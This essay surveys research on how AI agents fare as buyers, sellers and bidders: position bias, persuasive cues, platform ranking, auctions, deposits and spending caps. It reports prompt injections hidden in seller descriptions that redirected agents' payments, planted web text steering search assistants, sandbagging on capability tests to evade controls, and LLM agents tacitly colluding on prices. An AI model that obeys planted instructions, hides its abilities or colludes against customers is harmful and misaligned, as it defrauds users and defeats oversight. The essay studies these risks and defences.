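All of these messages pass through one server. Its operator could read every query, budget and offer and decide which arrives first, as if one company ran Ethereum's mempool and also built the blocks. The simulated marketplace had no stake in who won, so the experiments show only how agents behave when nobody abuses that position.

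### The first offer usually wins

Bansal and colleagues invented Mexican restaurants, contractors and customers for them, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses in a market. They scored each purchase as

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price, F is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise, and V is twice the average price of the requested items. When the researchers handed each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total.

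Every model favoured the first offer to arrive. Under some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it every time, without waiting to compare it with later ones. The most even split was GPT-4.1's in the contractor market, where it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. That 4.5-fold advantage is well below the 10-fold to 30-fold range in the paper's summary, which describes the other cases better.

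Even a small lead in speed is worth a lot of money. Suppose a business earns a margin of $20 on a sale. If it arrives first, it makes the sale 60% of the time and earns an average of $12.00 per request. If it arrives third, it makes the sale 13.3% of the time and earns $2.66. The difference is about $9.30 a request, or $9,300 a day for a business with 1,000 daily requests. A business whose costs are $15 higher, leaving a margin of $5, would still earn $3.00 a request by arriving first, more than the efficient business in third place. Since somebody always comes first, the businesses together gain nothing by getting faster, as with the traders who raced to reach stale offers on stock exchanges. But those traders were competing for offers that really were mispriced, whereas here arriving first pays only because the buyer doesn't compare offers.

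Taking the first offer can harm customers when offers differ, but if all are equally good, the customer loses nothing and avoids a delay. Some evidence of the harm comes from a test in which Bansal and colleagues lengthened search results from 3 businesses to 100. More choice should help a careful buyer, but customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads agents to contact worse matches, whose offers may then arrive early and win. They didn't test that explanation separately, and confusion from the longer list could have produced the same fall.

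### Do other tests find the same habit?

In the Microsoft market, the strongest models chose about equally among three identical businesses, whatever their order in the search results. By contrast, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that agents strongly preferred certain positions when they had to pick one product directly from a mock shop page. The page showed eight products in two rows of four, with positions shuffled and prices, ratings and badges changed at random.

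All three models preferred the top row, but they disagreed about columns. GPT-4.1 favoured the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two. The paper estimates that if all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and the one in second place in the top row about 27% of the time. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only a 17% increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 was even-handed in one study and strongly biased in the other, probably because the tasks differed. An agent that can write to all three listed businesses doesn't have to rely on the list.

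Allouah and colleagues then tried two fixes. They replaced the page with a plain text list of product data, which a marketplace might serve to agents, and separately told the agent to ignore position. Strong position effects remained after each. Telling the agent to ignore position and put price first made it much more sensitive to price, but some position bias remained. Asking an agent not to cheat had similarly little effect on reward hacking in *BAITBENCH*. Model upgrades don't reliably help either. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the position bias flipped from the bottom row to the top.

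These models are no newer than Microsoft's. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) report a more recent test, run between June and September 2026. They show a model two nearly identical products, give one an advantage such as a flattering sentence, and raise that product's price until the model chooses it only half the time. The extra price at that point is the price-equivalent of the advantage.

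For list order they used two identical products and no flattering sentence. At equal prices, every model almost always took the first. The price needed to change its mind varied enormously:

- 1.0% for GPT-4o
- 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6
- 1.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5
- 3.2% for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta
- 14.0% for GPT-4o mini
- more than 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and for Nova Micro, a small model from Amazon

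On a $130 pair of headphones, being listed first is worth about $1.60 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at least $104 with Nova Micro. The two models would have looked about the same in a test that recorded only how often each chose the first product.

The 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is hard to reconcile with the doubled price for Claude Sonnet 4 a year earlier. The newer model may be less biased, but the tasks also differ. When two products differ only in price, the cheaper one is clearly better. A choice among eight products that differ in brand, rating and reviews has no clear right answer, so position can influence the model more. Ordinary shopping looks more like the second case.

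The shop-page study and the audit both showed the agent all its options at once, so it is unclear whether newer models still pay the first business that answers when offers arrive one after another. The audit's results are somewhat encouraging for capable models, since a price difference of a dollar or two was enough to outweigh the advantage of being listed first. But an agent that pays before the second offer arrives can't compare prices.

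### What a negotiating agent gives away

On Ethereum, a sandwich bot profits by reading the worst price that a user will accept. A customer's agent has a similar limit, its budget, which it can disclose in conversation. In the Microsoft market, the businesses' agents didn't know customers' budgets or preferences at the start and learned what they could by talking. Bansal and colleagues' four research questions covered customers' gains, the length of the search list, manipulation and bias, but not whether agents gave away their limits.

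The experiment's scoring formula shows how much a leak could cost a customer. Suppose the requested items cost $15 on average, so that V is $30. A customer who pays $15 gains $15. A business that learned the $30 figure could ask for $29 and leave the customer with a gain of $1. The customer would lose that $14 if the agent accepted the first acceptable offer, but not if it also collected a rival offer at $15. The two weaknesses therefore make each other worse, and a business that is both fast and well informed gains most. The experiment gave each customer's agent the average price of what it was buying, which would help it recognise an inflated offer, but an agent shopping for something unusual may not have that figure.

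There is some evidence that opening offers sway agents. Buecheler and colleagues cite a 2025 bargaining simulation by Takenami, Huang, Murawaki and Chu, in which sellers' agents got higher final prices when instructed to start with an anchor, a figure meant to pull the negotiation towards it. Buecheler and colleagues report the direction of the effect but not its size, so it can't be compared with the price-equivalents in their own audit.

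Agents can also make themselves predictable by trading on a regular schedule. Suppose an agent spends 10,000 USDC on ETH every hour in the earlier fee-free pool of 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC. If nobody else trades, it receives 4.975 ETH. Now suppose a trader who has noticed the pattern spends 20,000 USDC on ETH just before the next purchase and sells that ETH just after it. The agent then receives 4.877 ETH, and the trader makes about $198, or 2% of the agent's purchase. A 2% limit on price slippage wouldn't stop this, because the agent's loss is just under 2%. Sending the transaction through a private channel would hide the purchase but not the pattern, which is visible in the earlier trades on the ledger. The trader does need to buy immediately before the agent and sell immediately after, with nobody trading in between.

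That calculation shows the mechanism but not how often it occurs. Agents in the Microsoft market didn't learn from earlier requests, so this kind of anticipation couldn't have appeared there. The best documented case of an automated trader being exploited because it was predictable still involves a conventional bot, jaredfromsubway.eth. The person who robbed it in 2026 relied on it to keep granting approvals as the amounts grew.

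### Controlling the messages as well as the order

The definition of MEV takes other people's pending transactions as given. When the traders are language models, those transactions depend on what the models have read. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, therefore describe generative extractable value, which extends the idea from controlling the order of transactions to controlling the messages and context that agents receive before they decide.

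One way to write it is to adapt the formula for MEV. Let m be the messages that the controller sends or alters, c the rest of the context it can arrange, such as badges and rankings, and A(m, c) the set of transactions that agents then submit. The value is

GEV(s₀) = max over m, c and σ in Σ(A(m, c)) of E[profit(s₀, σ)].

The profit is an expected value, E, because a model may respond differently to the same message each time. If the controller can't change the messages or the context, A is fixed and the formula gives ordinary MEV.

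The shop-page estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 show the size of the difference. Suppose a shopping site lists its own brand beside seven identical products from other sellers and earns $20 on each sale of that brand.

| What the site controls | Chance that the agent picks its brand | Expected profit per request |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; its brand is in the worst position | 4.5% | $0.91 |
| Position | 27.0% | $5.39 |
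| Position and an "Overall Pick" badge | 51.6% | $10.31 |

In this example, the badge adds slightly more than moving from the worst position to the best. The badge would also be hard to challenge, since a site can give one to its own brand without saying anything false about price or quality. The example assumes that the other sellers don't respond.

Sun, Xiong and colleagues distinguish two requirements. An agent's decision should stay the same when a seller rewords a message without changing its facts, and nobody should gain much from controlling order, messages or context. An agent can fail the first requirement without anyone profiting, and a marketplace can profit from its ranking even when no seller has persuaded an agent of anything.

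The audit of seller cues measures the first requirement in money. The table shows how much one added sentence raises the price a model would pay for a pair of headphones. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

| Model | "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" | "Recommended by audio experts" | "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" | "Only a few left in stock" |
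|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 19.8% | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% | 4.0% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 0% or less |
| Jev | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Paying more for a best-seller can be reasonable, because popularity is some evidence of quality if the claim is true. The clearest evidence of manipulation comes from the third sentence, which put positively the same fact that the rival product's description gave as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". GPT-4o would still pay 22.3% more for the product with the positive wording. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Jev, resisted most of the cues. But strengthening the best-seller claim to "#1" and 100,000 customers increased its effect to the equivalent of an 8.0% price difference for Claude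 Sonnet 4.6 and 15.4% for Jev. The audit used only six pairs of headphones, and rephrasing the task moved some of GPT-4o's figures by up to eight points, so the large differences between models are more reliable than the exact percentages.

In the Microsoft market, businesses could go beyond persuasion and hide fake system instructions in their descriptions, for instance that the health department had closed one named rival and the FBI was investigating the others. These attacks often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the attacker, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. Milder edits can also work. Allouah and colleagues let an AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features, and the product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on which model did the buying. A quarter of the rewrites produced a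 large gain and the rest no clear change, but a seller can easily try again.

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), as described by Buecheler and colleagues, found that text planted on web pages could make real search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competitors'. As the attacks spread, the assistants recommended all the products less often. If every seller plants such text, the advantage may disappear while the damage remains. Bots on rollups likewise spend most of a prize on competing for it.

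The agent that checks the work can also be persuaded. Markets for services often hold the payment in a contract until an evaluator, which may be a language model, approves the result. Sun, Xiong and colleagues tested a proposed Ethereum standard for such contracts on documents whose correctness a program could check. When an appointed evaluator decided, the contract paid for all 12 faulty submissions and only 8 of 16 good ones. When the contract required a valid check, it paid for none of the faulty ones. The researchers chose the evaluators' behaviour for the test, so these figures don't measure how often evaluators err. They show that a contract that works correctly still acts on the evaluator's mistakes.

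### When the platform and the sellers both learn

A marketplace that earns money from sellers has its own reasons to exploit agents' biases. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates one platform, six sellers of differing quality and one AI buyer. The platform chooses how much its ranking depends on sellers' payments, which products get badges, and whether to show decoys. Sellers choose how much to pay for prominence and how aggressively to write their descriptions. The platform and the sellers learn by trial and error which choices earn them the most.

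The buyer is a formula. It gives product i the score

Uᵢ = α × qᵢ − β × pᵢ + Bᵢ,

where q is quality, p is price and B adds up the effects of position, badges, persuasive text and decoys. It then chooses product i with probability exp(Uᵢ) / Σ exp(Uₖ). Persuasive text has more effect in a prominent position. Affonso measured the consumer's surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price, over 100 runs of 20,000 rounds.

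| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Sellers' persuasion helped consumers as long as the platform ranked by quality. Better sellers earned more per sale and could spend more on their descriptions, so the best products tended to have the most persuasive text. Once the platform let sellers buy the top places, the worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%. If the separate effects of persuasion and paid ranking had added up, consumers would have lost 17.4%. They lost more than twice that, because the ranking determined which products buyers noticed and the text then persuaded them to buy.

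Neither side needs to contact the other. Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion, and argues that competition law would struggle with it because enforcers usually look for evidence of coordination. The platform is in a similar position to Ethereum's proposers, who can sell places in a block without knowing which trades will harm users. But a user can find a sandwich attack on the public ledger afterwards, while a customer who receives one recommendation from an agent may never see the alternatives.

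In a second test, Affonso fixed the ranking rule and let only the sellers learn. Their persuasion helped consumers even when payments made up two-thirds of the ranking, and did great harm only when payments made up all of it. Regulators probably can't infer from this that a platform could sell a good deal of prominence without hurting anyone. The sharp jump in harm may depend on how the simulation spaces out the sellers' qualities and bids, and a real marketplace would usually have less exact information about product quality than the simulated one.

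The larger weakness is the buyer, which has the same biases in every round, never learns from a bad purchase and can't move to another platform. Affonso points out that a shared AI model concentrates risk, because a trick that works on it works across millions of purchases. But developers replace models often, and the flip in Gemini's preferences suggests that sellers may have to learn the tricks again after each update.

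Position bias alone cut consumer surplus by 29.4% in the simulation, about four-fifths of the full effect. The effect disappeared when Affonso removed all the biases. He calibrated position bias mainly to the shop-page results for 2025 models. If first place is worth only about 1% of the price, as it was when Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared identical headphones, the loss would probably be much smaller.

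## Which remedies carry over to markets where AI agents trade and bid?

A market of AI agents differs from Ethereum in two ways that affect which remedies will work. First, an ordinary online marketplace has an operator who knows the participants and can expel a seller who floods the market with offers, which nobody can do on an open ledger. But the operator can also reorder or withhold offers, so the profit from ordering may go to the platform. Second, language models make mistakes and respond to persuasion, so a model may not bid honestly even when honest bidding is the best strategy for a rational bidder.

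### Changing the order of offers

A marketplace could hold all offers for a fixed window, such as two seconds, and then show them to the buyer's agent together. As in a frequent batch auction, a seller would gain nothing by answering a little sooner. The agent would still have to compare the offers well. In Buecheler and colleagues' audit, a small price difference affected the choices of the more capable models more than list order did, but this was not true of some smaller models. The operator could also read the offers during the window and use them to price its own brand. If the best offer was $95, it could list its own product at $94.

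Random order stops the operator from favouring a seller, if outsiders can check the draw. On a blockchain it encourages bots to send many copies of a trade, but a marketplace that knows its sellers can limit each one to a single offer. Random order doesn't improve the buyer's choice, though. Suppose two sellers offer the same headphones for $130 and $200. The AI model Nova Micro, which would pay over 80% more for the first product listed, would usually buy the $200 pair when it came first. Random order would put that pair first half the time, so the customer would overpay in between a quarter and a half of purchases.

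The operator could instead sell priority openly and pass the proceeds on to customers, much as MEV-Share does for backruns. An open sale shows buyers that a seller paid for its place. But it doesn't protect buyers who are easily persuaded, as Affonso's simulation of paid ranking showed.

### Do language models bid honestly?

Sealed bids prevent rivals from reading an offer and adjusting their own. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes a message format in which each bid goes only to the auctioneer, who can still read it, and carries a cryptographic commitment that prevents the bidder from changing it later.

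Albayaydh and Zhao also tested whether models bid honestly in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which a winner pays the loss that its presence causes the other bidders. With one item, that loss is the second-highest bid. Three agents valued the item at 40, 65 and 90, so honest bidding would give it to the third agent for 65. They ran the auction 30 times with each of two models from Meta.

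| Model | Item went to the right bidder | Winner bid exactly 90 | Range of winning bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 75–100 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 90 |

The smaller model's errors cost nothing here, because any bid above 65 wins at the same price. If the rival had bid 80, a bid of 75 would have lost the auction and missed a profit of 10. If the rival had bid 95, a bid of 100 would have won and paid 95 for something worth 90. An operator who checked only who won would have missed this difference between the models. Llama 4 Scout was consistent across 30 runs of the same small auction, but that doesn't show it would bid honestly with other values or instructions.

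In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) varied both. They drew three bidders' values at random between $0 and $49 and compared the sealed auction with an ascending clock auction. In the clock auction, the price rises in steps, each bidder chooses whether to stay, and the last one left pays the price at which the runner-up dropped out. The two formats should give the same result. The table shows the average gap between four older models' bids and their true values.

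| Model | Sealed bids | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The clock makes the safe choice easier to see. While the price is below the bidder's value, staying one more step can't earn less than zero, which is what leaving earns. A sealed bidder has to reason about every bid the others might make. The models' written plans show that they often bid slightly below their value to keep a margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids.

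It also helped to tell the models that a bid determines whether they win but not what they pay, which cut the average size of the error from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking them to think about the other bidders raised it from $3.16 to $3.93.

Newer models made almost no errors under the standard rules, averaging about 3 cents across GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But when Zhu and colleagues described the same payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70. It often applied the formula for an auction in which winners pay their own bids, which for three bidders means bidding two-thirds of the item's value. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. An operator would therefore need to test the exact text of its rules on each model, and again whenever a developer updates the model.

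A seller's message can also change bids. Sun, Xiong and colleagues prove that if messages can move each bid by at most δ, a second-price auction loses at most 2δ of value. Suppose δ is $5 and two bidders value an item at $90 and $82. A message that lowers the first bid to $85 and raises the second to $87 gives the item to someone who values it $8 less. If the message instead raises both bids by $5, the same bidder wins but pays $5 more. With values of $90 and $88, the winner would pay $93, which is $3 more than the item is worth to them. One defence is to fix the buyer's value before the agent reads any sales talk, and to have an ordinary program calculate the bid from that value and a standard list of facts.

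### Deposits for agents that make mistakes

A deposit deters cheating if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. But an honest agent that sometimes errs will lose its deposit too. Let g be the gain from cheating, D the deposit, q the chance that someone proves a fault, m the profit from an honest job and ε the honest agent's error rate. The deposit deters cheats and still leaves honest work profitable only if

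g < q × D < m / ε.

Such a deposit exists only if ε is below m/g. If a job earns $5 and cheating would earn $100, the agent must make fewer than one mistake in 20 jobs. With a 2% error rate and a 50% chance of proof, any deposit between $200 and $500 would work, but with a 6% error rate, none would. This assumes that nobody can tell a mistake from fraud.

Hiring several evaluators may not reduce errors, because they may make the same mistakes. Sun, Xiong and colleagues had language models judge 120 answers, 72 of which people had rated below the passing mark. Qwen3.5 9B approved 19 of those 72. When Gemma 4 E4B also had to approve, 17 of the 19 still passed, and Gemma had returned no usable score for the other two. A majority vote of these two models and a third, Ministral 3 3B, approved 34 of the 72. If evaluators' errors have a correlation of ρ, n evaluators are equivalent to only n/(1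 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so nine evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.8. Larger deposits would not correct errors that the models share.

### Testing what an agent can do

An operator might test agents and set their permissions according to the results. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study this for an agent whose goals and abilities are both unknown. They assume that an agent can hide its abilities by failing a test on purpose, but can't pass a test that is beyond it.

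What the operator can learn about agents depends on how their ability and goals are related. If more capable trading agents are less biased against the people they work for, the operator can give wide permissions to agents that pass a hard test and narrow ones to the rest. Capable agents have a reason to show their ability, and weak, biased agents can't imitate them. In the model, the operator does as well as if it had known every agent's abilities and goals from the start.

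Now suppose the more capable agents are more biased. The operator would want to restrict them more tightly, but they can fail the test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and receive the looser permissions meant for weak agents. Testing then achieves nothing, and the operator does best to offer every agent the same permissions.

Bergemann and colleagues also show that a designer can use several agents to check one another. If the agents hold different beliefs about each other, a scoring rule for their reports can make any outcome achievable, as long as rewards are free and unlimited. That assumption is more plausible for a developer who sets training rewards than for a marketplace that pays other people's agents in money.

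The theory requires the designer to commit to the rules in advance and the agent to behave as if it consistently pursued a goal. Claude Sonnet 5 used the wrong auction formula, which doesn't fit the second assumption well. The test must also be secure, because an agent that cheats, as some did in Thaman's experiments, can fake an ability.

### Limits on what an agent may sign

Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. In another case, an attacker planted commands that made an agent called AIxbt send $100,000. A payment cap enforced by the wallet, outside the model's control, limits both kinds of loss. A cap of $200 per payment would have blocked the mistaken tip. An attacker could still request many small payments, so the wallet also needs a daily cap and a list of approved recipients. The wallet should also count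 open approvals, since an attacker emptied jaredfromsubway.eth by using hundreds of them at once.

*Treating autonomous agents as untrusted participants*, an undated forum essay, says that developers of coding agents already treat their agents as untrusted. It cites leaked source code from Anthropic's Claude Code, in which a layer of software blocks any action that changes something unless a rule allows it, and holds some actions for approval. The essay suggests recording an agent's limits on the ledger, so that the system that makes the payment also enforces the limits. It reports no tests of this proposal.

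Spending limits don't stop an agent from making a bad purchase within its budget. Sun, Xiong and colleagues cite an experiment in which planted instructions changed the product ranking in a shopping prototype built on AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents. A valid signature shows that the agent agreed to the terms, but not that it had good reasons. What the signature covers also matters. In a local test of x402, an open standard that lets websites charge agents, an attacker could substitute another item at the same price until the payer's signature covered the request itself.

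### Why sealing and batching don't stop collusion

Sellers' agents can keep prices high without reading one another's current offers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer showed this in 2024 with GPT-4 agents running two competing firms for 300 rounds. They told the agents to maximize long-run profit, and prices soon rose above the competitive level without any communication. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt affected how far prices rose, and the agents' plans suggested that they were trying to avoid a price war. Agrawal and colleagues (2025) have since studied collusion between language models in double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both name prices.

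Lee's experiment has four firms, each run by the cheapest model from one of four developers at its minimum reasoning setting. Each unit costs 1, the competitive price is 1.33, and a monopolist would charge 2.05. All the firms set their prices simultaneously each round, so the market is already a series of sealed batches. The agents coordinate through a table of the past 20 rounds. The collusion index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit, and each row of results covers 20 runs of 200 rounds.

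| Who runs the four firms | Average price | Collusion index | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

GPT-5 nano's score was negative because its firms' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left, not because the firms competed. The customers who stayed paid more than a cartel would have charged.

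A firm that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 for one round. If its rivals then returned to competitive prices for good, it would earn 0.08 a round. The cut therefore pays only if the firm values the next round's profit at less than about 54% of this round's:

(0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08) = 0.54.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses a model of this type to argue that differences in patience undermine collusion, because the least patient agent has the most to gain from undercutting. But after the first 30 rounds, Lee's Gemini and Claude agents responded to a new undercut by lowering their own prices only about one time in five. They kept prices high, seemingly more from habit than calculation, since rivals often wouldn't have punished a cut.

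Mixing models doesn't reliably restore competition. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be chance. None of the seven mixtures differed significantly from its uniform counterparts once Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, though the market with one of each model looked much more competitive. In mixed markets, Gemini's firms set the highest prices but earned less than Claude's and DeepSeek's, which charged slightly less. A regulator who fined only the firm that led prices up could miss the ones that gained most.

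Telling agents not to collude doesn't seem to be enough. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) compared a ban in the prompt with outside enforcement in two-firm markets where the firms chose quantities, and only enforcement reduced collusion. A marketplace operator is well placed to enforce a ban because it sees every price. But in Lee's market, sales revenue is about 20% higher at the monopoly price than at the competitive one, so an operator that takes a percentage of sales would lose money by enforcing it.

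### Will agents trade in open markets at all?

Agents may end up trading mainly on closed platforms, where the operator knows who owns each agent, reverses fraudulent payments and bans repeat offenders. Anonymous attackers would then be rarer, and Ethereum's experience would be a poor guide to the main risks, though it would still be relevant to the operator's control over the order of offers.

One reason to expect open markets is that companies are already building payment systems for them. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, offers wallets for agents, and the payment protocols x402 and AP2 support dollar-pegged tokens. Marino and Juels stress that nobody can generally freeze a blockchain account, although the issuers of some dollar tokens can freeze those tokens. Albayaydh and Zhao report that more than 150 organizations have adopted A2A, Google's open standard for communication between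 agents.

A platform can adopt these protocols without agents trading through them, and closed platforms can use them too. Sun, Xiong and colleagues examined the first 10,000 agents listed on Ethereum in the public registry ERC-8004. Only 628 had any feedback, and one issuer had written 645 of the 980 entries. Of the 219 feedback documents the researchers could read, two contained structured references to a payment. Agents can trade without leaving feedback, so these counts don't measure how much they trade, but they give little sign of a busy open market so far.
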